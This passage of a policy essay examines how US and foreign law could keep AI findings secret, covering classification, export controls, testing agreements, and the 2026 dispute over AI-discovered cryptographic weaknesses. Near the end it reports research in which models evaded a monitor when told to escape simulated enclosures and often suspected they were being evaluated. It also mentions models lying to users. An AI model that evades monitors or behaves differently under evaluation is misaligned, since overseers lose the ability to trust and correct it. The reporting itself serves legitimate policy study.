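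Officials also may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to restrain competition, or to prevent embarrassment to "a person, organization, or agency". That wording should cover an AI company as well as the agency that bought its model. But the ban depends on the official's motive, and an official who can point to a real security risk may still classify an embarrassing result. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. People with authorised access can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. An outsider would usually have to learn that the document existed, request it under freedom-of-information law and sue over the refusal.

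An official who has significant doubt is supposed to leave the information unclassified. In 1941 the Commissioner of Patents told his reviewers to do the opposite. If the official does classify the information and can't name an earlier date for release, it normally stays classified for ten years, but the period can be as long as 25. The order's own sanctions, which range from a reprimand to dismissal, apply only to officials, contractors, licensees and grantees.

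### When a model's answer could be born secret

None of the four findings concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material, so none is Restricted Data. The safeguard test could qualify if it were about nuclear weapons instead of biological ones.

*AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University legal analysis by Zhang and Henderson, argues that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. It relies on the *Progressive* case, in which the government argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together. Language models are good at this kind of synthesis.

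Zhang and Henderson distinguish closed models from open-weight ones. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and filtering is extremely difficult. Zhang and Henderson think those weights might be born secret from the moment training put the information there. A developer could then possess the weights illegally without knowing it until someone's question drew the information out.

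Communicating Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Judge Warren treated that condition as met once he had found the hydrogen bomb article potentially harmful. Zhang and Henderson think a court could reach the same conclusion about a developer, especially one that had publicly warned about the nuclear risks of its models. If they are right, the law gives developers a reason to stop issuing warnings. The Attorney General could also ask a court to block a planned release, and officials could use a subpoena to examine what a developer's model produces.

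This probably overstates the risk to developers, because it relies heavily on a temporary order by one trial judge, and a company that filters its model's answers is less obviously inviting harm than a magazine that knowingly prints a bomb design. The risk to testers looks more serious. A private tester who gets a model to describe a weapon can't tell whether the description is right without seeing secrets. An official could check it, but confirming the design would also disclose something, as the Argonne scientists complained in 1979. A safeguard failure involving nuclear weapons would therefore be hard to publish in any detail. American law has no equivalent category for biology.

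Zhang and Henderson also warn that federal nuclear law might override state laws on the same risks, such as the liability for mass-casualty harm in a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. They want the federal government to set clear thresholds and create a testing process that both small and large developers can use. They are not sure that controlling information is the right approach. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public sources, and a capable model could help far more people do the same.

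### Export controls and the exemption for published work

The Commerce Department's export rules do not cover technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions, so all four researchers could put their results online without an export licence.

The rules matter more before publication. Sharing unpublished know-how with foreigners can require a licence if the subject is on the control list, which includes technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens and for breaking codes. Sharing the model's raw answers from the safeguard test might therefore require a licence, and so might sharing an unpublished method of attacking the cipher. Nothing on the list obviously covers a study of deception.

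A separate exemption protects fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, but it can lapse if they accept restrictions on publication. A researcher who agreed to hold back a paper as a favour to an agency might then need a licence to discuss it with a foreign co-author. The H5N1 researchers ran into a similar problem in 2012.

For a time the control list also covered some AI models. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, added the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule excluded open-weight models because their developers had published them, according to the National Law Review. It also excluded any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced open one, so the threshold would rise as open models grew. Even this rule covered only weights, which a report on how a model behaves does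 not contain.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that date, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, although people often describe the announcement as a withdrawal. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule. According to a law firm's client alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed the model-weight category on 19 November 2026. In the eighteen months between the announcement and the repeal, anyone exporting such weights without a licence was relying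 on the department's press release.

The export rules usually haven't covered testing a model over the internet either. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the department has long held that no export occurs when foreigners use software on an American server, provided they can't download it or receive controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position, mainly to stop companies based in China and certain other countries from renting large amounts of computing power abroad.

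The department still had some power over models after the repeal. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the department was about to release two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from export controls. A government that can restrict a model can make it harder for foreign researchers to test that model, even if it has no power over what they publish.

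### What a testing agreement can add

An agreement can cover any of the four findings, because its reach depends on what the researcher signs. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave developers a new reason to sign such agreements. It directed the NSA and other agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It also directed them to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

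The White House order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for publishing or releasing a model. A developer can refuse to take part and keep control of its own findings. A developer that takes part will probably receive some results about its own product that it can't publish. The government produces the benchmark scores, so officials can classify them if they meet the other conditions.

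The scheme also includes confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. These seem meant mainly to protect the developer's secrets while officials have access to the model, but the two sides could also agree to limit what the developer publishes. The benchmark measures cyber abilities, so it is more likely to produce something like the cipher weakness than a result about deception or biology.

A careful agreement would keep the agency's questions and scores secret while leaving the company free to publish its own tests. Otherwise, a company that later found the same weakness on its own would have to show that it had not relied on the secret results.

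### The case for a new secrecy law

Mark and Scher argue that government approval of models before release and classification of AI research could both be made to work legally. They compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science, which implies that controlling chips alone would not be enough.

Mark and Scher do not think any agency could start classifying private AI research under present law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes. They also reject the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require reports from AI developers, as a basis for classification. That law helps the president secure supplies for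 national defence, while classification would restrict the spread of information.

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too. Labeling a paper secret would not violate the amendment, but stopping its author from publishing would be a prior restraint. The government would then have to meet Justice Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for meeting that test with a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival, and in September 2025 they saw no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to the atomic bomb. They therefore claim only that a secrecy law could survive a constitutional challenge if the government brought hard evidence to each case.

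One proposed model is the Atomic Energy Act, whose "born secret" rule treats nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment it is created. The rule has gone almost unchallenged since 1979, but this is weak evidence that it would survive a challenge, because no appeals court has ruled on it. Judge Robert Warren, who blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb that year, was also dealing with a weapon that everyone knew would work, which may not be true of the danger described in an AI finding.

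A bigger problem is that Stewart's test fits the wrong findings. The cipher weakness comes closest to meeting it. If the cipher protected bank transfers and nobody had a repair ready, criminals might use a published attack within hours, and a judge could reasonably order a short delay. The government would have some chance of suppressing the exact questions that defeated the safeguard, but very little chance of suppressing the fact that it failed. It is hard to see what direct damage publishing the deception result would do. Mark and Scher compare advances like the training method to nuclear science, but the method would probably fail the test too, because any harm would be slow and indirect.

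Advertising gets less protection than other speech, but a research paper does not become an advertisement because a company paid for it. This weakens the suggestion that courts might give commercial research less protection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech even though the information was sales data about doctors' prescriptions.

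Mark and Scher have a stronger argument about releasing models. They doubt that the First Amendment protects a model's weights, which they compare to object code because it instructs a machine and explains nothing to a reader. Even if weights were protected, they think the government could defend a narrowly drawn licensing rule by showing a compelling interest, which is easier than proving immediate damage. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But *Holder* concerned help given directly to groups the government had named, and left people free to speak independently of those groups. The ruling might help the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it is much less useful against a tester who describes the model in public.

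### What Congress would have to write

The statute would first need to give a named agency clear authority over privately produced AI research. According to Mark and Scher, Congress would not have to list every measure, but it should leave no doubt that the agency's powers include classification.

They also want Congress to exempt the agency from much of the normal rulemaking process. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60 (or 180 for a complex rule), and review of the final version 90 more. By their count, approval of a new form to collect information from developers can take 208 days, but their total leaves out the last review on their list, which would bring it to 268. AI methods could change several times before such a rule took effect.

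Skipping public comment would save time but make a vague definition more likely, which is dangerous for a law that restricts speech. For licensing schemes, Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts require: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A law that banned papers outright would need at least these safeguards. It could define the secret narrowly, for example as working instructions for defeating a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons, and still let researchers publish the fact that the safeguard failed. The agency could have a few days to prove its case to a judge, and the ban could end automatically unless the judge renewed it. Inman proposed something similar for cryptography in 1979, including compensation.

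Other terms would matter more to safety than to the courts. The researcher would need permission to report a flaw to the model's developer and to other developers whose models might share it. Compensation could not depend on lost sales, because someone who tests safeguards usually has nothing to sell. Judges would also need the power to enforce the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment, since an agency and a company may both want to keep quiet about a model that deceives its overseers.

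Even a well-written law would be hard to enforce. People can share AI research, and do some of it, on a personal computer. Mark and Scher concede this and cite Jack Teixeira, whose leak of American military secrets circulated in Discord chat rooms in 2023. They also note that prosecutors often avoid trials over secrets because the evidence could reveal more secrets.

### Britain, the European Union and China

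British ministers have limited power to stop publication through export law. Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 bars them from restricting communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or the release of information to the public, unless the restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be. The National Security Act 2023 is broader in one respect than American classification, because information can be "protected" whoever owns it. But the main disclosure offence applies only if the person acts for a purpose they know, or should know, is prejudicial to the country, and there is a link to a foreign power, so it would be hard to convict someone who published any of the four findings to warn users. The Official Secrets Act 1989 is a greater risk for civil servants and government contractors, including those who test AI models for the state.

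The European Union has no general power to classify private research. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports exempts public information and basic scientific research from its technology controls. But the Dutch government's treatment of Fouchier's flu paper under an earlier regulation shows that officials may read such exemptions narrowly.

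The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 78 requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential. The developer can still publish its own results, but if it does not, only the developer and the regulator might know about a serious failure.

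China has the broadest powers of the three. Its state secrets law, revised in 2024, allows scientific and technological information to be classified. Its patent law provides for secret handling of inventions that affect national security or major national interests, and requires a secrecy review before anyone seeks a foreign patent on an invention made in China. Under the Cryptography Law, the ciphers that protect state secrets are themselves state secrets, so discussing a flaw in one would be especially risky.

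The Chinese rules closest to a ban on safety findings cover security flaws in network products and took effect in September 2021. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer has a fix, unless they have assessed it with the manufacturer and reported it to the authorities. They also may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the manufacturer. These rules would fit a cipher weakness in a commercial product fairly well, but it is less clear whether they cover a chatbot that someone can talk into giving dangerous answers.

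## What the US government did with AI findings in 2026

In 2026 the US government stopped publishing the results of its own AI tests and, by several accounts, asked three companies to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption. It is not known to have used a secrecy order or gone to court in either case. The halt in publication was publicly visible, but the requests are harder to confirm because most public information about them comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

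### The testing centre that went quiet

The government's civilian testers work at a small centre in the Commerce Department, known for most of the year as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November its name had changed to CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, replacing "AI". An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the centre's troubles. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since.

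On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the basis for the NSA's classified cyber tests and the voluntary early-access scheme. On 10 June *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The *Journal* cited several people familiar with the matter. The instruction could have come before the order or just after it.

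In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. By 8 November, according to ABC News, the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

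The claim that the centre was told to stop publishing relies on anonymous sources, though the evidence for the halt does not. A centre with little money, departing staff and no permanent director might publish less without being told to. But a sudden stop is more consistent with an instruction than with a slow loss of staff, and the *Journal* had reported the instruction about two months before Congress started asking questions.

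It is less clear how much the instruction covered. The *Journal*'s sources described capability reports, Congress asked about safety, and the Associated Press wrote of research in general. Officials may have widened the ban over the summer, or the three may have used different names for the same documents. A test of whether a model will help someone break into a bank's computers measures both what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. Officials would have had trouble publishing the safety findings from such a test while withholding the capability findings.

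The administration needed no secrecy law for any of this, because an agency can choose not to publish its own reports. If the reports are unclassified, people can still request them under freedom-of-information law, though the agency may find an exemption other than classification that lets it refuse.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished designing the early-access scheme in August. Early that month the administration called in executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it told them that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to build biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that many details of the process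 were confidential.

On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the framework. A month later Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects Britain's testers, who have examined American models before release.

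The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records about the framework under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy for the White House, later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Classification is only one of several exemptions an agency can use to withhold records, so the refusal doesn't prove that the framework is classified. Part of it may well be, because the June order classified the NSA's measurements from the start.

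The framework isn't itself a finding, but outsiders need it to know which findings companies give the government and what a company agrees not to publish when it takes part.

### Models held back

Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the June order ruled out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence. One episode from before August shows how a voluntary scheme could come to work like a licence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the administration briefly cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos for foreigners, including some of its inventors. This was probably the export restriction that the Commerce Department was preparing to remove at the start of July.

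In the other episode, the government only made a request. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would first release its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to two people who spoke to The Information. One of them said Altman thought this was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. The administration had just had a tense dispute with Anthropic, which gave OpenAI a new reason to cooperate.

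VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios exclusive published on 6 December, that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He called this something like a secret regulatory regime and said it was not entirely clear why officials kept it quiet.

VandeHei did not name the models, his sources or any legal power. The published evidence doesn't show whether he was counting Mythos and GPT-5.6, which were already public knowledge, or meant models that the public hasn't heard of. If he meant Mythos and GPT-5.6, his story adds little beyond the NSA's involvement. If he meant unknown models, the government has secretly stopped products from reaching the public, which would be a much bigger step than withholding test reports.

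### What the models found

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in programming mistakes, so they have always existed. Both companies reported them to the government.

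The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department institute that sets civilian encryption standards. Cryptographers designed these newer methods to resist attacks from a future quantum computer, which could quickly solve the mathematical problems that protect older methods such as RSA. The newer methods use different mathematics, so a flaw in the older ones does not necessarily affect them.

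VandeHei reported that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI privately that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This fits the companies' own account. A mathematical weakness can reduce the work an attack requires and still leave it impractical, as differential cryptanalysis did with DES in 1990.

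It isn't public whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness. If they did, two groups found it within months of each other, and a third might soon find it too. If they found different ones, the episode suggests instead that there are many weaknesses to find. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. Those dates would help outsiders estimate how long such a secret can last, which the statistical studies of secret patents could not measure.

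### The pauses in October and November

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered research on cryptography because the NSA asked them to, according to two anonymous people who spoke to Reuters. Geo News ran the Reuters story of 6 December as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the two people said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that the company had lost nearly two months as a result. Google's work nearly stopped in November. The story gives no date for OpenAI, but The Information had reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acted at the NSA's request.

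VandeHei agreed that the administration had asked for a pause but was not sure that every company had complied. Neither company mentioned a pause in the joint statement. They wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time to act, but they could have written this whether or not the research had stopped.

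Four news organisations reported a pause, but only a few people would have known about the request, and the same ones may have spoken to several reporters. The stronger evidence is that the accounts take different views of the pause. Reuters' sources described researchers' frustration and stressed the pause's drawbacks, so they may have wanted it to end, while VandeHei thought the government was being smart. It would be odd for both to describe a request that never happened.

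The best evidence on the record comes from Altman, who called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He said the government had rightly taken it upon itself to decide how people do such work and "who sees what when". He didn't describe the pause, but he would have had little reason to defend the government's authority in those terms if it had made no demands.

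Nobody outside has seen the request, so it is hard to say how voluntary the pause was. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a critical commentary by an independent security expert, describes a shutdown that the NSA has already imposed, but Reuters' sources called it a request. A company that needs the same government to review its next model might see little difference between a request and an order.

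A pause also goes further than secrecy. An inventor under a secrecy order can keep working on the invention alone, and KMS could keep working on fusion under its contract, but the companies, if the reports are right, stopped the work. The nearest precedent is from the 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their research on gas centrifuges.

One fear among intelligence officials, according to VandeHei, was that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress on encryption. That is an argument for stopping the research as well as keeping it secret, because results that don't exist can't be stolen. The same argument applies to any powerful result a company produces on computers it may not be able to defend.

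### The warning of 2 December

In a press release on Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which handle classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had told the government about new findings that made some of today's encryption less secure. It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they could, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet may still expose messages sent today. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the release at length.

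The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a calmer joint statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that they said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In separate guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve for its own use. Some of them are widely used to secure websites.

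Eight technology companies backed the call, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the three developers. But according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the NSA did not say what the discoveries were or which systems they affected. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told her such a warning was "quite rare".

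At least one company that had not reported a discovery knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not yet give all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, the two main older methods. Prince didn't explain why he couldn't say more in the post, which Tsai quotes. He might have signed an agreement or only made a promise.

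The shortage of detail had quick effects. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost much of its value, and Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption, according to Geo News. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption but thought businesses should still switch quickly. NIST issued a statement the same day. Soghoian wrote that the government still would not say which methods were weak, and that the experts who could explain were staying quiet.

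Soghoian also asked whether the NSA already knew. The question is natural, given that GCHQ discovered RSA early and the NSA knew early on about differential cryptanalysis. If the agency had found the same weaknesses years ago, it would have had its own reasons for wanting the companies to stop, since publication would end any use it made of them. This is speculation, and the NSA would be unlikely to confirm it.

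According to VandeHei, the companies' reports led the NSA to issue its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. If so, the agency put the security of civilian systems ahead of a possible advantage in reading other people's messages, which it has often been accused of failing to do. It was able to do this without revealing the method because the replacement standards already existed, and people could switch to them without knowing what was wrong with the old ones.

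### What the companies said on 5 December

The joint statement is the most useful document in the affair because it comes from two named companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They also planned to finish moving their systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

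The government approved of the statement. The White House shared it on X along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential". Clayton's office oversees the NSA, and Trump has chosen him to lead a new task force on AI.

The companies did not cite any law or order that required them to keep the methods secret. Responsible researchers who find a serious flaw usually give people time to fix it before publishing, and both companies use the encryption in question in their own systems. They may well have withheld the same details if the NSA had said nothing. We can't tell from the statement how much the government influenced their decision.

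The companies may have disagreed with the agency that asked them to slow down, though. They quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, even though they wrote their statement in close consultation with the agency. They also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones working on AI.

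Anthropic had recently published some of its cryptography research, in papers on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. According to the statement, the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that work. The public doesn't know who decided what to publish and what to withhold.

Both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards on the commercial models also affect people outside the companies. A university cryptographer who relies on those models to test a cipher may find that they no longer help, even though nobody has told the cryptographer to stop.

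### The NSA's proposed rules

The pauses may turn into something more permanent. The two people who spoke to Reuters said the NSA had sent AI companies a set of proposed rules. Geo News lists three:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-powered code-breaking.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

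Anthropic and OpenAI are already doing something like the third. The second resembles the review scheme that cryptographers joined voluntarily in the 1980s. The large difference is that an author then could ignore the NSA's answer and publish. The first has fewer precedents. Private-sector employees often need clearances for government work, but the government has rarely demanded them for theoretical science.

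Reuters could not find out whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement. There is no public text to analyse, so it is unclear whether the rules would cover a professor who uses a rented model or only staff at the three companies.

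A clearance rule would also require researchers to sign secrecy agreements. These would leave them with much less protection than Howard Morland had and might give the government enough control over their results to classify them. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it.

Within a day, the proposals drew criticism from large companies and independent experts, who insisted that controls on research would harm national security, as Geller (2026) reported on 7 December in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. Geo News noted that clearances for AI-powered code-breaking would be the tightest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

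### Which legal powers officials used

The table sets out the main steps, with the strongest evidence for each and the legal power behind it, where one is known.

| Step | Best evidence | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI stops publishing reports, by June | Anonymous sources for the instruction; anyone can see the halt | None needed for the government's own reports |
| Foreigners lose access to Mythos, until about July | Public reports that the government imposed and lifted the ban | Export controls |
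| OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6, June | Two people describing what Altman told staff | None; a request |
| The government keeps its testing framework private, from August | The missing document, and the refusal to Protect Democracy | Executive Order 14409 for the scheme; freedom-of-information exemptions for withholding records |
| The administration rejects or pulls back several models, no dates given | One reporter's unnamed sources | None reported |
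| Companies pause code-breaking research, October and November | Anonymous sources, with some support from Altman | None reported; a request |
| Companies withhold their methods, 5 December | Their own signed statement | None cited |
| NSA proposes clearances and a first look, by 6 December | Two anonymous sources | None known |

Officials used only one power in the table, export control, to compel a private company, and they applied it to a model. None of the entries is a formal ban on publishing a finding. This fits the earlier legal analysis that no existing power clearly covers a mathematical flaw that a private company finds with its own model.

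Requests have an advantage for the government because a company that agrees to one has nothing to challenge, whereas a court could review a written rule as a possible prior restraint. Requests can also leave no public record, so the absence of a published order is weak evidence that nobody threatened one. The NSA may have mentioned a legal power in private, or a company may have asked its lawyers and decided that complying was easier than finding out whether it could refuse.

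### Company redactions and British publication

Some findings stayed private for commercial reasons. On 5 November METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data, but before publication it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

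No official is known to have asked for those redactions. Anthropic owned the data and could decide how much to show, much as it could have kept a trade secret. It also had a safety argument, since a method that speeds up one laboratory would speed up its rivals. Outsiders cannot judge how far that argument applied to each deleted passage. Some of what looks like government secrecy about AI would exist without government involvement.

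Britain's AI Security Institute, meanwhile, kept publishing safety findings about some of the world's most capable models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, released in December, reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute also reported that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2, tested before the American company Anthropic released it, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation.

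British officials were no more open than the Americans about encryption. Tsai quotes a report of 3 December in which they confirmed that a discovery affected cryptography currently in use and said there was "no immediate threat", but did not say what the discovery was. They may not have been free to, since American companies had made the discovery and reported it to the American government.

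## What secrecy would do to AI research

In the December 2026 argument over encryption, people disagreed about who should decide when AI companies publish the attack methods they find, and about whether the research should slow down. Hardly anyone wanted the companies to post the methods online the day they found them.

Sam Altman would leave the decision to the government, which he expected to "set the plan and the rules of engagement" for cryptography, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*. He said on a podcast that encryption was something of a special case because of the government's strong interest in it, so his view may not extend to other AI findings.

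Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, also wants companies to consult the security agencies and take care over what they release. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing down discovery, which she opposes (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). OpenAI and Goldwasser both have interests here, since OpenAI would probably be among the few companies allowed to see secret results, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

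### Keeping capabilities from spreading

If a developer finds a way to train equally good models with much less computing power, publishing the method lets more people build dangerous models. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that governments and developers may need to restrict what people publish about such "algorithmic secrets". Mark and Scher argue that classification could keep sensitive research away from rogue actors even when private companies do the work. A training method has no flaw for defenders to repair, so they lose little when it is kept secret. Companies already keep many of these methods secret for commercial reasons.

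It is less clear that the secrets would last. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that they are often small pieces of knowledge, which are hard to secure. He cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, which a university department could afford.

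The nuclear cases suggest that secrecy lasts longest when a rival needs expensive equipment and years of practice as well as the idea. This is only partly true of AI methods. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so finding out which are worth using takes far more chips. Secrecy might therefore hold back a small group for years but a large Chinese company for only a few months. Geo News reported that, according to one of Reuters' sources, some estimates put Chinese models just 90 days behind American ones.

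### Secrecy and an international halt

A few months' delay is worth little unless someone uses the time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to use it to halt progress towards AI far more intelligent than people, which the institute has long warned could cause human extinction. Under their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would maintain the halt until developers could build such systems safely, which might take decades.

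The agreement would limit the size of training runs and monitor the chips. Researchers would keep finding ways to train better models on the same hardware, so the coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

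Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying such a ban. One is prepublication review of permitted research that comes close to the banned kind, with the Invention Secrecy Act and the born-secret doctrine as precedents. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls that figure speculative. Enforcement would also have a large gap, because the draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and half of those earlier advances required only eight.

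Classifying AI research without halting it could even make a halt harder to enforce. If a government classified training methods but let its companies keep working, their models would keep improving and fewer outsiders would notice. Other countries would then have more trouble checking that nobody was cheating on a halt. Scher suggests watching published research for signs of forbidden work, as nuclear inspectors do, and he relies heavily on whistleblowers. Under classification, that research would no longer be published and whistleblowers could face prison.

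The case for a halt depends on published safety findings too. Scher and colleagues argue that developers don't know how to control very capable systems, and they cite public reports of models lying to users and of people getting past safeguards. Governments would need a lot more evidence like that before agreeing to give up so much. Someone who wants a halt therefore has good reason to hide capability findings and publish safety findings. But officials who can't easily separate the two may suppress both. Scher himself warns that the checks could lead governments to suppress legitimate research, deliberately or by accident.

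### Hiding flaws from attackers

Safety findings would be kept secret for a different reason, to give people time to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. The best historical support for this kind of secrecy is differential cryptanalysis, which IBM and the NSA kept secret without harming DES users.

Most computer security researchers are wary of this approach. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military code system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. They concede that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. Someone else can still find a hidden flaw, the owner feels safer than he should, and other designers don't learn to avoid the same mistake, as happened with the Japanese cipher FEAL.

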